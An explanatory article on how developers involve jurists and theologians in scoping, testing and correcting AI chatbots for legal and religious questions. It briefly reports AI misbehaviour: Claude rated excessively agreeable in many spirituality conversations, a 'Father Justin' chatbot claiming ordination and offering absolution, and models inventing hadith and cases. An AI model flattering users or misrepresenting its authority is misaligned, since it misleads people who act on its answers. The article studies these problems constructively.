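# Building and testing AI systems with legal and religious scholars

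## What it means to build and test an AI system with jurists or theologians

People now ask AI chatbots questions about law and religion, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit or whether an anaesthetic breaks a fast. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They write fluently even when they are wrong, and readers without training in law or theology often cannot spot the errors. Developers therefore turn to domain experts, people trained and recognized in the relevant field, such as lawyers, judges, rabbis and theologians. Sometimes the experts only comment on a finished product, but in codesign they also help decide what to build and how to judge it.

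### How many people ask

The clearest figures for legal questions come from the UK, where researchers surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3 per cent) had gone to a chatbot for help with it. Among people aged 18 to 24 the share was 26 per cent. Hardly any relied on the chatbot alone, but they had consulted a solicitor less often than people who did not use a chatbot (33.9 per cent against 44.6). The researchers recruited through an online panel, which will have missed people who are seldom online, so the true share of chatbot users may be somewhat lower.

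The numbers for religion are bigger and harder to interpret. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million religious enquiries a week, 45 per cent of them about Islam and 34 per cent about Christianity, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). That implies roughly 31 million enquiries a week about Islam, but perhaps few of them are requests for a ruling. Half of the questions about Christianity were attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, and some people may have been asking about a faith other than their own.

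About a third of practising Christians in the United States told the polling firm Barna in November 2025 that they had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month. In *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, DeRose (2026) wrote of a "small but devoted group". The two accounts are compatible because Barna's third includes anyone who asked a single Bible question that month.

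Requests for personal advice make up a much smaller share. In a sample of roughly 639,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude, about 6 per cent sought guidance on what the user should do, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Law and spirituality were two of the nine categories. Four others accounted for 76 per cent of the guidance conversations, so law and spirituality together made up at most about 1.4 per cent of the whole sample. These figures exclude people who asked only for information, such as what the law is. Anthropic's automatic classifier rated Claude as excessively agreeable in 38 per cent of the spirituality conversations, compared with 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall.

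People ask more practical questions of services built for one faith. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe an Islamic assistant of that name that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. They sorted a random 10,000 conversations by hand and found that questions about what to do, such as whether food on a shared platter is permissible, were about as common as questions about what Islam teaches.

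### Why a right answer depends on where, when and who

Testing an AI system on arithmetic doesn't require an expert, because anyone with a calculator can check the answers. Some questions in law and religion also have answers that can be checked, such as whether a verse is in the Qur'an. The shares in an Islamic inheritance can be calculated by rule once you know the school of law and the surviving relatives. However, Mouhoub (2026), in *Islamic Large Language Models*, warns that many models explain such cases convincingly while getting a step wrong.

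The right answer to most legal questions depends on the country and the year, so a test question needs to specify both. For example, a private landlord in Scotland cannot end a tenancy that began in or after December 2017 without giving a reason. In England, landlords could still do so in 2024, and Parliament passed an Act in 2025 to change that.

Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the body of rulings that jurists derive from the sources of Islamic law, above all the Qur'an and the hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Common-law judges develop doctrine from statutes and earlier cases in a broadly similar way, and rabbis derive halakha, Jewish law, from the Torah and the Talmud. A school of law, or madhhab, is a tradition of fiqh with its own methods and rulings. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali; most Shi'a follow the Twelver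 school. Islamic rulings often vary by school much as laws vary by country, except that a school applies to its followers wherever they live. A closer parallel is the difference between Ashkenazi Jews, who traditionally avoid rice and beans at Passover, and Sephardi Jews, who generally eat them.

Muslims owe a small charitable gift, zakat al-fitr, at the end of Ramadan. Hanafi jurists let people pay it in money, while the other three Sunni schools classically hold that they should give food. A chatbot that replies "money is fine" is therefore correct under Hanafi law but wrong under Shafi'i law. Mouhoub proposes that the system state whether it is following one school, a majority view or a modern fatwa body. However, Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school on a multiple-choice test of fiqh, even though its developers instruct it to present the main positions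 fairly.

Sources also differ in rank. An Act of Parliament overrides an earlier judgment, and a supreme court binds the courts below it. In Islamic law the Qur'an comes first. Scholars grade the reliability of each hadith as sound, good or weak, partly by examining its chain of transmission (isnad), the list of people who passed the report down. So a chatbot can quote a weak hadith word for word and still mislead if it omits the grade.

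Qualified experts also disagree with one another. Judges on the same appeal court dissent without being thought incompetent. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, makes the same point about fiqh, where jurists expect principled disagreement, within bounds, and regard it as often productive. They also separate definitive evidence from presumptive evidence and add caveats to match. Ahmad worries that a chatbot's uniform tone hides both the disagreement and the strength of the evidence, so that an invented answer, a weak report and a contested but well-established position can look equally authoritative. In testing, two qualified reviewers may therefore give the same answer different marks without either having made a mistake.

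Finally, some answers count only if the right person gives them. A fatwa is a non-binding legal opinion that a qualified jurist, called a mufti, gives in reply to a question. It resembles a barrister's written opinion, which gives considered advice without the force of a judgment, or a responsum, a written reply on a point of Jewish law from a posek, a rabbi whom others recognise as competent to decide such points. In each case the author's standing is part of what the questioner is asking for. Makers of fatwa-generating apps seem to accept this. According to *From Virtual Ifta’ to AI Islam* (2026), their disclaimers show a reluctance to blur the line between fatwas and other religious advice. Some religious bodies are firmer. Egypt's fatwa authority forbade relying on AI to interpret the Qur'an, as Aaj News reported in *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible*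 (2026).

Professional or religious standing brings accountability. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, clients of a regulated solicitor are protected by professional oversight and a complaints process, while users of an AI legal tool may have neither protection. Ahmad writes that a mufti answers for a ruling before the community and before God. With a chatbot, developers, institutions and the people who assembled the data share that responsibility, so it is hard to say who would answer for a bad ruling.

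### What an invented source costs

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present invented or misattributed content as fact. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who in June 2023 fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The error came to light because opposing lawyers in litigation have a strong reason to check each other's citations. A tenant who cites an invented case in a letter to a landlord has less protection, and might give up a good claim or press a hopeless one.

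Usually no opposing party is there to challenge an invented hadith. The person who asked may pray or fast differently from then on and pass the saying along to relatives. The invention also does a harm that has no real counterpart in secular law, because Muslims take the Prophet's words as a source of law and a model for life, and scholars have always treated knowingly attributing false words to him as a grave sin. Kadous and colleagues write that a model which invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority". They also give an example of an invented practice from ChatGPT, which as late as mid-2025 told users that washing the knees was a preferred part of the ablution before prayer. No verse, hadith or school of Islamic law supports this.

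A clerk with a good library could catch many errors of this kind. Experts are needed for the harder task of judging whether a genuine source supports the ruling that a chatbot bases on it.

### The evaluation loop

Developers improve an AI system by testing it, judging its answers, changing it and testing it again. This evaluation loop has five steps, and a jurist or theologian can contribute something different at each.

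1. Set the scope. The team decides which questions the system may answer, for whom, under which law or school, and when it should decline. An expert knows which questions turn on facts the user has not given, and which ones only a court or a qualified scholar can settle.
2. Write questions. Experts draft test questions, usually with a reference answer, the answer they have set down as correct. A fixed set of questions with scoring rules is a benchmark. An expert can spot the question that has two right answers because the schools part company on it.
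3. Score answers. Reviewers mark what the system wrote against a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain and what counts as an error. Experts may do the marking or write the rubric. They can also check the work of an automatic judge, a second language model that does the marking in their place.
4. Resolve disputes. Where reviewers differ, somebody has to work out whether one of them slipped, the rubric was vague, or the field itself is divided. Only someone who knows the field can recognise the last of these.
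5. Change the system. Developers alter the system's instructions, the texts it searches or the underlying model, and the loop starts again. Experts can rank the faults by how much harm they do and check that a repair has not caused a new one.

Ansari's developers set its scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question, where they define it as an assistant in the Sunni tradition. Later, an outside benchmark, IslamicLegalBench, exposed a weakness in questions that need extended reasoning, and the developers replaced the underlying model. A jurist can read and correct a system prompt line by line because it is ordinary prose, and Ansari's is public. Hardly any jurist could say which model to use instead, so jurists can help most with that decision by describing precisely what went wrong.

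### What each role lets an expert change

"Experts were involved" can mean anything from one phone call to veto power. The table lists the main roles in rough order of influence.

| Role | What the expert does | What the expert can change |
|---|---|---|
| Person consulted | Answers developers' questions or comments on a draft | Nothing directly; the developers choose what to take up |
| Labeller | Marks individual answers by someone else's rules | The marks on those answers |
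| Author | Writes questions, reference answers or rubrics | What counts as a good answer for every system that takes the test |
| Adjudicator | Rules on disputed marks | The final mark, and often how reviewers read the rubric afterwards |
| Partner with power to block | Reviews the system before release and may refuse it | Whether the public gets the system at all |

A scholar has more influence as an author than as a labeller. A Hanafi scholar marking answers against a Shafi'i key can record that an answer doesn't match, and can perhaps complain in a comment box, but the key stays the same. An author could have specified the school in the question. Adjudicators have influence because they decide last. In the TREC Legal Track, an American series of tests of search software for lawsuits, a first-pass reviewer labelled each document and a senior lawyer decided the appeals.

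One person may hold several roles in the same project. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching consultants wrote model conversations, helped develop the rubrics and reviewed the chatbot's output, while a scholar from the university's teaching centre set the project's aims and requirements. The same division of labour applies to work with jurists or theologians, though this project was in neither field. Some consultants knew too little about AI to design scoring criteria with confidence, so offering experts that role is not enough.

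Scholars who have power over a system's individual answers may not have power over the system as a whole. Singapore's Islamic Religious Council uses a tailored language model to speed up research for fatwas, and qualified religious teachers oversee the final rulings, according to a ministerial reply to Parliament, MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026). The council runs the project itself, so it can also stop using the tool. Scholars who advise a commercial developer have less control over the system unless their terms grant it. Ahmad recommends advisory boards of jurists, review of model updates and a clear route for scholars to correct errors, but a board that reviews an update cannot necessarily refuse it. Even a veto is of little use to experts who had no part in the earlier steps, because they will have to decide whether to use it based on the results of tests that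 other people designed.

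## Deciding what the system may answer

Domain experts should help set the system's scope, the first step of the evaluation loop, because some tasks are much riskier to hand to a system than others. Developers could easily treat this step as a product decision and make it alone.

The table lists four tasks in order of risk.

| Task | Example in law | Example in religion | What the system has to get right |
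|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a text | Quote the section of an Act on tenancy deposits | Quote a verse about fasting | The wording and the reference |
| Summarising positions | Explain how courts have read that section | Set out what each Sunni school holds on paying zakat al-fitr in money | The range of views and who holds each |
| Applying a rule to a person's facts | Tell a tenant whether the landlord broke the rule | Tell a diabetic whether an injection breaks the fast | The facts, including any the user left out |
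| Giving a ruling or legal advice | Tell the tenant to sue | Tell a couple that they are divorced | All of these, and the standing to decide |

Anyone with the book can check a quotation, but checking a summary takes a specialist. When a system applies a rule to somebody's circumstances, even a specialist who reads the conversation afterwards may miss an error, because the user may never have mentioned the fact that mattered. Users may also mistake the system's answer for a ruling. Someone who reads "your fast is broken" will probably act on it, even if a disclaimer says it isn't a ruling.

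### What religious authorities allow

Someone who often used AI apps to get Islamic rulings asked Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, whether this was allowed. Its reply, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, says that AI is lawful in principle but that nobody may rely on it for a fatwa. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, accepts using AI to locate texts, summarise scholars' positions, explain terms and translate. He writes that a teenager may ask a chatbot a religious question but should take a serious personal or family matter to a qualified person. According to Aaj News, Dar Al-Ifta also forbids relying on AI "independently or entirely" to interpret the Qur'an. This wording seems to allow a reader to use AI if they check the result against a recognised commentary.

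Delegations from more than 80 countries met in Egypt in August 2025 and recommended developing AI tools for fatwa work and training muftis to use them, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025). They also wanted to warn the public against AI applications that nobody reviews.

At its 2023 national conference, scholars from Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, decided that Muslims may ask AI about religion but may not adopt its answers as a guide to practice. Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission on the question, said that nobody could yet guarantee that the answers were true and that the systems were biased because non-Muslims still made them, the Indonesian news agency ANTARA reported. The conference recommended that NU build its own AI, with content from people who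 have the authority to give fatwas. In June 2026 the news site Kompas still listed the decision among the conference's landmarks, in *Rekam Jejak Munas NU*. Muhammadiyah, Indonesia's other large Muslim organisation, issued no ban and encourages its preachers to use AI, according to Adeni's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Source of Islamic Information*.

NU's rule is hard to build into software because a chatbot can't tell whether a user will act on its answer. Developers have to translate it into something they control. For example, the system could set out what each school holds and never tell the user what to do.

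The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a body of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default on six conditions, including a lawful purpose, protection of information, and honesty and transparency in use. The resolution covers AI in general and does not mention fatwas, so it does not settle whether machines may issue them.

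Judaism has no central authority to rule for all Jews, but rabbis have long distrusted rulings by people who know texts without understanding them. In the Talmud's tractate Sotah, the sages call those who rule directly from memorised teachings destroyers of the world. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explains that such people don't know the reasons for a teaching and so apply it to cases that only look similar. A posek, a rabbi who decides questions of Jewish law, could object to a chatbot's rulings for the same reason.

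The Catholic Church does have a central authority. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025, two Vatican departments insisted that people keep ultimate responsibility for decisions they make with AI. The rule on confession is older and stricter. Under canon law, only a priest can give absolution. In April 2024, the American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot that played a priest, "Father Justin". Users reported that it claimed to be ordained and offered them absolution, and within days the group relaunched the character as a layman. A written scope that excluded the sacraments would have exposed the problem before launch.

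### The arguments over machine rulings

The case for a complete bar would hold even if a chatbot never made mistakes. According to Dar Al-Ifta, a mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, trustworthy, upright in public and in private, and able to derive rulings. It says that people who lack these qualities cannot be relied on, even if they are capable of independent legal reasoning. Dar Al-Ifta also argues that "no current applications" match a scholar's flexibility. Better software could weaken that argument, but it would not meet the requirements of faith and character.

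Intention also matters. *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay from Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS), recounts a conversation about loudspeakers. A loudspeaker that carries the call to prayer has no intention, but listeners can know that the person at the microphone has one. The writer's companion argued that nobody can have that assurance about AI. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about ijtihad, the reasoning by which jurists answer new questions. The word means striving to the utmost, and in Sunni tradition God rewards a jurist who errs after a sincere effort. A language model can copy the result of that effort but may be unable to make the effort itself.

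Finally, a mufti needs to know the person who is asking. ‘Ayyad writes that years of disagreement, money trouble or worry about children may lie behind a question about marriage, and that the couple may need mediation before a ruling. Rulings can also depend on custom, and Dar Al-Ifta cites the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who held that applying a custom-based ruling after the custom has changed is contrary to consensus. A model trained on centuries of fatwas may repeat such a ruling.

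These objections apply to a machine acting as a mufti, but much less to a mufti who uses one. A scholar who reads a draft, questions the person who asked and signs the answer has every qualification on the list. The draft itself doesn't need intention, just as a library catalogue doesn't. The tens of millions of religious questions ChatGPT receives each week suggest that people will ask anyway. If trustworthy services refuse to answer, people may go back to a general chatbot that no scholar supervises.

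The argument for supervised use is the stronger of the two, provided that the supervision is real. A mufti who skims and signs 200 drafts a day isn't judging them, and won't have asked the questioners about their circumstances, such as their marriages. A scope that allows supervised rulings should state how many drafts one scholar may approve in a day and when the scholar must speak to the questioner.

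### The same line in secular law

American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. Definitions vary, but in general anyone may publish information about the law, while only a lawyer may advise people on their own cases. England and Wales reserve much less, mainly a short list of activities such as conducting litigation, and anyone may give legal advice. The maker of a chatbot that tells a tenant to sue may therefore be breaking the law in Texas but not in England.

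These rules don't necessarily improve the advice. In 1999 a federal court in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills, leases and similar documents, as the unauthorised practice of law. Within months the state's legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, which made the program legal without requiring any improvement in the documents it produced.

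Consumer law can address the quality of the product more directly. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's and of hiring no lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The older issue of unlicensed practice arose again in March 2026, when the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

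Lawyers defend licensing on much the same grounds as muftis defend their qualifications. Both point to training, a duty to the person asking, and accountability for mistakes. The usual objection is that people who can't afford a lawyer get none of these protections. A developer can partly meet both concerns by having the system explain the law freely but refer questions about what someone should do to a supervised adviser, if one is available.

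### Finding the risks before building

Experts can help set a system's scope before it is built. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two years of codesign with American lawyers on medical AI tools. Two lawyers joined as partners and helped write seven fact patterns, which are invented accounts of a client's situation for a lawyer to analyse. The researchers emailed eight other lawyers fact patterns matched to their fields and asked for a legal memo in reply. They chose memos because lawyers learn not to give opinions without preparation. They then interviewed each lawyer for 15 minutes within a week or two.

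One fact pattern concerned a hospital tool that translates doctors' messages to patients. The tool is supposed to remove private health information, send the remaining text to an outside company's language model, and then put the information back. A doctor uses it to translate into a language they can't read, and it later emerges that the private information did reach the outside company. The lawyers had to say what claims the patient might bring and against whom, how they would defend the doctor, and what they would have advised the doctor to do beforehand. They also had to list any missing facts that could change the outcome.

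That last request produced much of the useful material. For example, the lawyers wanted to know whether the hospital required doctors to use the tool, because doctors who chose it freely would be legally expected to take more care. They thought patients would be most likely to sue the doctor, whom they had met, although the hospital had the most power to prevent the harm. The team turned the memos into a checklist for hospitals, covering the stages from before purchase to everyday use. One item is to consider whether a human translator would be better. Another is to require, in the contract, error measures that match the harms the law recognises.

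The study relied on eight lawyers and hypothetical facts, so it can show which risks lawyers notice but not how often those risks occur. Nobody has yet shown that a hospital using the checklist has fewer problems. Mansi and colleagues also point out that the law doesn't recognise every harm to patients. The lawyers' main advice to patients was to refuse the tool.

The method would carry over easily to religion. A team could send a mufti a story in which a husband tells a chatbot that he said "I divorce you" during an argument, and the chatbot replies that his marriage is over. The mufti would list the missing facts: the exact words, how angry he was, whether he had said them before, and which school the couple follow. For each missing fact, the system should either ask the user or decline to answer.

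### Declining and handing over

A written scope has no effect until the system enforces it. The simplest mechanism is abstention, where the system declines to answer, ideally because it lacks grounds to do so. Islamic scholars have long respected abstention, and Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. They add that declining isn't enough for complex matters such as financial dealings, where a competent system should notice gaps in the question and ask about them.

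If the answers still don't bring the question within scope, the system should hand it over to a person, along with the facts it has already collected, so that the user doesn't have to start again. A system that only tells people to "consult a scholar" has declined the question without handing it over. Handovers require staff. If a service as busy as Ansari handed over nine in ten conversations, its scholars would receive more than 100 questions a day.

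A stricter design limits the system to answers that scholars have approved in advance. The software shows the stored answer closest to the question, unchanged, or declines if none is close enough. It can't invent a hadith because it doesn't write anything, whereas a model that retrieves approved texts still composes the reply. But the software can still pick the wrong answer. Atif and colleagues distinguish a school's established rulings from fatwas, which fit a particular situation, and a fatwa for a traveller may mislead somebody at home. Stored answers therefore need a note of the facts they assume and, given al-Qarafi's warning about custom, a review date.

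### Accuracy against abstention

Atif and colleagues also tested how well language models decline to answer when they should. Their benchmark, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly about worship, taken from an encyclopedia of fiqh published in Kuwait. Each question has a reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and in English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One question is about funeral prayers for someone whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe and the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not.

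The researchers first had six models answer every question. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in English, with 46 per cent of its answers fully correct, against 41 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37 per cent for Fanar, an Arabic-focused model. In Arabic, GPT-4o and Fanar tied at 28 per cent, just ahead of Gemini at 26 per cent. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it drafted the question-answer pairs, which people then checked, and also scored the answers. Still, a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it.

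The team then gave the three leading models a tenth of the questions and told them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. The prompt warned the model that it would go to jail for a mistake. A stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined. In Arabic, GPT-4o declined 38 per cent of the questions under the stricter prompt and got 30 per cent wrong, which leaves about 32 per cent right. Under the milder prompt, Gemini declined 90 per cent and got about 9 per cent right and 1 per cent wrong.

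Which of them is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a system earns one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and loses a set number of points for a wrong answer. Over 100 questions at the Arabic rates, the scores would be:

| Points lost for each wrong answer | GPT-4o | Gemini | A system that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
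| 5 | −118 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −268 | −1 | 0 |

GPT-4o is the better choice only if wrong answers do little harm. Once a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini is better. If the harm is ten times the good, the safest system is one that never answers.

Gemini is still a poor choice. Every question in FiqhQA has an answer in a standard reference work, and setting out what a school holds is a task that even Dar Al-Ifta accepts. A service that declined nine in ten such questions would lose most of its users. Gemini didn't decline consistently either. With the milder prompt in English, it declined only 20 per cent and got about 40 per cent wrong. Fanar declined fewer questions in English under the stricter prompt, 4 per cent instead of 25, so threats in a prompt are evidently a weak way to limit what a system answers.

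These figures come from only 48 questions in each language, so Gemini's 9 per cent is about four answers. The models are also old now, but newer tests suggest that models don't learn to decline simply by becoming more accurate. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a wider range of Islamic law. The best was right about 68 per cent of the time, but some were right less than half the time and still declined fewer than 1 per cent of questions.

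Developers can measure how often a model declines to answer, but they need experts to judge how serious an error would be. A mufti might accept some mistakes about the recommended way to wash before prayer but almost none about whether a couple are still married. The team should set a separate penalty for errors on each kind of question, and test the system in every language it will support.

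## Choosing the experts and agreeing terms with them

Two muftis might set very different penalties for the same mistake, so the choice of experts affects every later step of the evaluation loop. Developers and experts also need to agree on hours, pay and what will happen to the experts' material. The choice of experts and the terms agreed with them are hard to undo once a model has been trained on that material.

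### Whom to recruit

Experts with formal credentials are the easiest to vet. Anyone can check whether an English solicitor holds a practising certificate, or ask a university whether it awarded a degree in canon law. But a credential doesn't show that anybody follows the holder's advice. A rabbi becomes a posek, an authority who rules on Jewish law, mainly because communities and other rabbis bring him their questions, and no examination can replace that. Such recognition better shows whose answers people will accept, but it is harder to verify and can favour a popular preacher with little training. A team can ask for proof of training and the names of a few people or institutions that already send the candidate their questions.

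Recruiting only people who hold a religious office can exclude others who know the subject well. Nearly all Orthodox rabbis are men. Since around 2000, Orthodox women have trained as yoatzot halacha, advisers on the Jewish laws of menstruation and marital relations, partly because many women would rather discuss these matters with another woman. A panel open only to rabbis would exclude these advisers.

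Academics and practitioners know different things. A law professor may be able to trace a rule on deposits through a century of cases, while a housing solicitor knows what tenants forget to mention in the first phone call. The difference can be greater in religion, since a leading academic authority on Hanafi law need not be a mufti or even a Muslim. Such an academic can check whether a summary of the Hanafi position is accurate, but the team needs someone who has dealt with couples when it decides what the system should do if a husband asks whether he has just divorced his wife.

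A single authority works quickly and gives consistent answers. That suits a body like Singapore's Islamic Religious Council, which already issues the fatwas that its tool helps to research. But one person's habits may become the standard without anyone noticing. A panel reveals disagreements, but it costs more and needs a rule for settling them, such as giving a single authority the final decision, as the TREC Legal Track did.

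The experts also have to match the system's scope. A lawyer from London is the wrong person to check answers for tenants in Glasgow. It is less obvious how finely to divide religions. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give advice that fits the user's own faith, using separate sets of scenarios for seven religious traditions and for secular philosophy. The team began with one set of 100 Protestant scenarios covering six families of denominations, and gave the models a single guide to Protestant counsel. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models averaged 0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios but only 0.32 on the Methodist ones. The team concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped the set.

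For the replacement set, language models answered 50 ordinary pastoral questions once for each of seven Protestant traditions, using only the texts that tradition considers authoritative. The advice was the same on 78 per cent of the questions and differed in substance on 16 per cent, including some about oaths, money and the use of force. The new set keeps 36 questions on which the traditions agree. So one panel of Protestants could probably handle most everyday advice, but a Mennonite and a Presbyterian may need different answers about joining the army. To check that its questions represented Protestants at large, the team compared them with two evangelical statements, but its expert reviewer pointed out that mainline Protestants wouldn't accept those statements as representative.

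Whoever picks the experts may influence the results more than any single expert does. Developers who pick the experts themselves can move fast and find people who work well together, but they may end up with people who agree with them. If a professional or religious body nominates the experts, its members are more likely to accept the results, but a national fatwa council, for example, might not nominate a critic of its rulings. A reasonable compromise is to take nominations from several bodies and publish the names of those chosen and the reasons for choosing them.

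### Anthropic's dialogues

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, said in its May 2026 blog post *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had talked with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and academics. The discussions were mainly about moral formation, the process by which a person (or perhaps a model) comes to have a good character. The company planned to approach legal scholars and other groups next.

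Anthropic hoped that the conversations "might inform" the values it trains Claude to have, the range of behaviours it chooses to test, and the content of Claude's constitution, the document describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. It named no decision that the participants control, so they were only consulted, which is the role with the least influence. One session did lead Anthropic to try out a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments, but the company picked that idea from the discussion and will decide what to do with it. Anthropic did not list the groups or mention pay, consent or credit.

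About 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic in late March, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, says he was invited by email. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, says he heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. Recruiting through acquaintances quickly finds people who already understand the technology. It is much less likely to find a village imam or a rabbi who distrusts computers, even though their congregations will also use chatbots.

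The early meetings were with Christians. In late April, Anthropic brought together participants from several traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Scientific American's list, which may be incomplete, does not include Islam, the subject of nearly half of the religious questions people ask ChatGPT. Anthropic has not published the full list, so outsiders cannot tell who was left out.

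Green found everyone in his meeting eager to listen, but he also recalled the question of "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, gave the Associated Press a more favourable account of a meeting she attended with Christians from different denominations (Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*). Anthropic's staff explained their models in lay terms, then the visitors gave feedback. Sullivan thought the company engaged with religion more rigorously than others she had spoken to, and called the meetings "pretty nerdy", which she meant as a compliment.

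Her account is good evidence that the company took its guests seriously. It is little evidence of how much influence they had, which she could hardly have observed from one meeting. The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use chatbots to learn to read. Developers may get ideas from a conversation that broad, but they won't get a rubric or learn which answers about fasting are wrong.

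### Whether a panel can represent a religion

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects that such consultations assume every religion contains moral principles that developers can extract. He told Fauria that developers who assume this will favour some traditions and distort others. The idea of religion as a "rule book" comes from religions built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It fits poorly where people don't see their religion primarily as a system of ethics, and even in the scriptural religions it leaves out much of how believers live.

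Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, extends the objection by saying that people who practised what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. If so, reserving one panel seat for "Hinduism" assumes too much. A priest at a Shiva temple in Tamil Nadu and a devotee of Krishna in Gujarat may have different rites, texts and teachers, and neither can speak for the other.

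Averaging the moral views of different traditions can produce a position that none of them holds. The idea is popular, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025, apparently speaking loosely, that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever" of humanity's moral view. But Ashkenazi custom is to avoid rice at Passover and Sephardi custom is to eat it, so the average would be to eat a little rice, which neither custom prescribes. Weighting by population would also nearly eliminate Jewish views, because there are more than a hundred Muslims for every Jew. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears this kind of blending. He says living traditions do learn from one another, but gradually and on their own terms, whereas AI often "throws it all together".

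Unlike Altman, Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on a full range of religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, and that it isn't aligning the model with any one tradition. This avoids the averaging problem when a user asks what Sephardi Jews do. But when a user asks how to behave without mentioning a tradition, the model still has to answer from some viewpoint.

Keane's objection matters most for that kind of general advice. It has less force for a service that answers questions about zakat or tenancy deposits, because its users want a rule and jurists have written one down. Even there, a team that relies too heavily on books will make mistakes. Kadous and colleagues saw this danger when building their Jewish scenarios. They rejected the Shulhan Arukh, the best-known code of Jewish law, because it would have turned every dilemma into a legal question and because nobody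 can reach an accurate verdict from a legal text without its commentaries. They chose *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century guide to character, instead. But they still chose a text for every religion. For Buddhism they picked the *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings, though they conceded that no single canon serves all Buddhist schools.

A team can reduce the problem by asking experts for cases before principles. A temple priest may have no theory of business ethics but can probably describe the last three quarrels over money that worshippers brought to the temple, and what happened in each.

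### Who sits on faith-led panels

Religious groups have also started to test AI systems themselves. For its *AI Christian Benchmark*, The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, had scholars mark seven AI platforms on seven common questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) checked whether models mention religion at all when asked 150 everyday questions about matters like grief and forgiveness. They belong to a consortium of four universities with different affiliations, according to the podcast host DZ Kalman on Sinai and Synapses: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore announced in July that it is developing a test of how chatbots handle questions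 between faiths (ICJS, 2026).

| Project | What it covers | Who wrote, marked or reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Christian Benchmark* | Christianity | Seven scholars, none with a Catholic or Eastern Orthodox institution among their listed affiliations |
| AllFaith, by Wingate and colleagues | Religion in general | 16 authors: ten at Brigham Young, two at Baylor, two at Notre Dame, one at Yeshiva and one at a private foundation |
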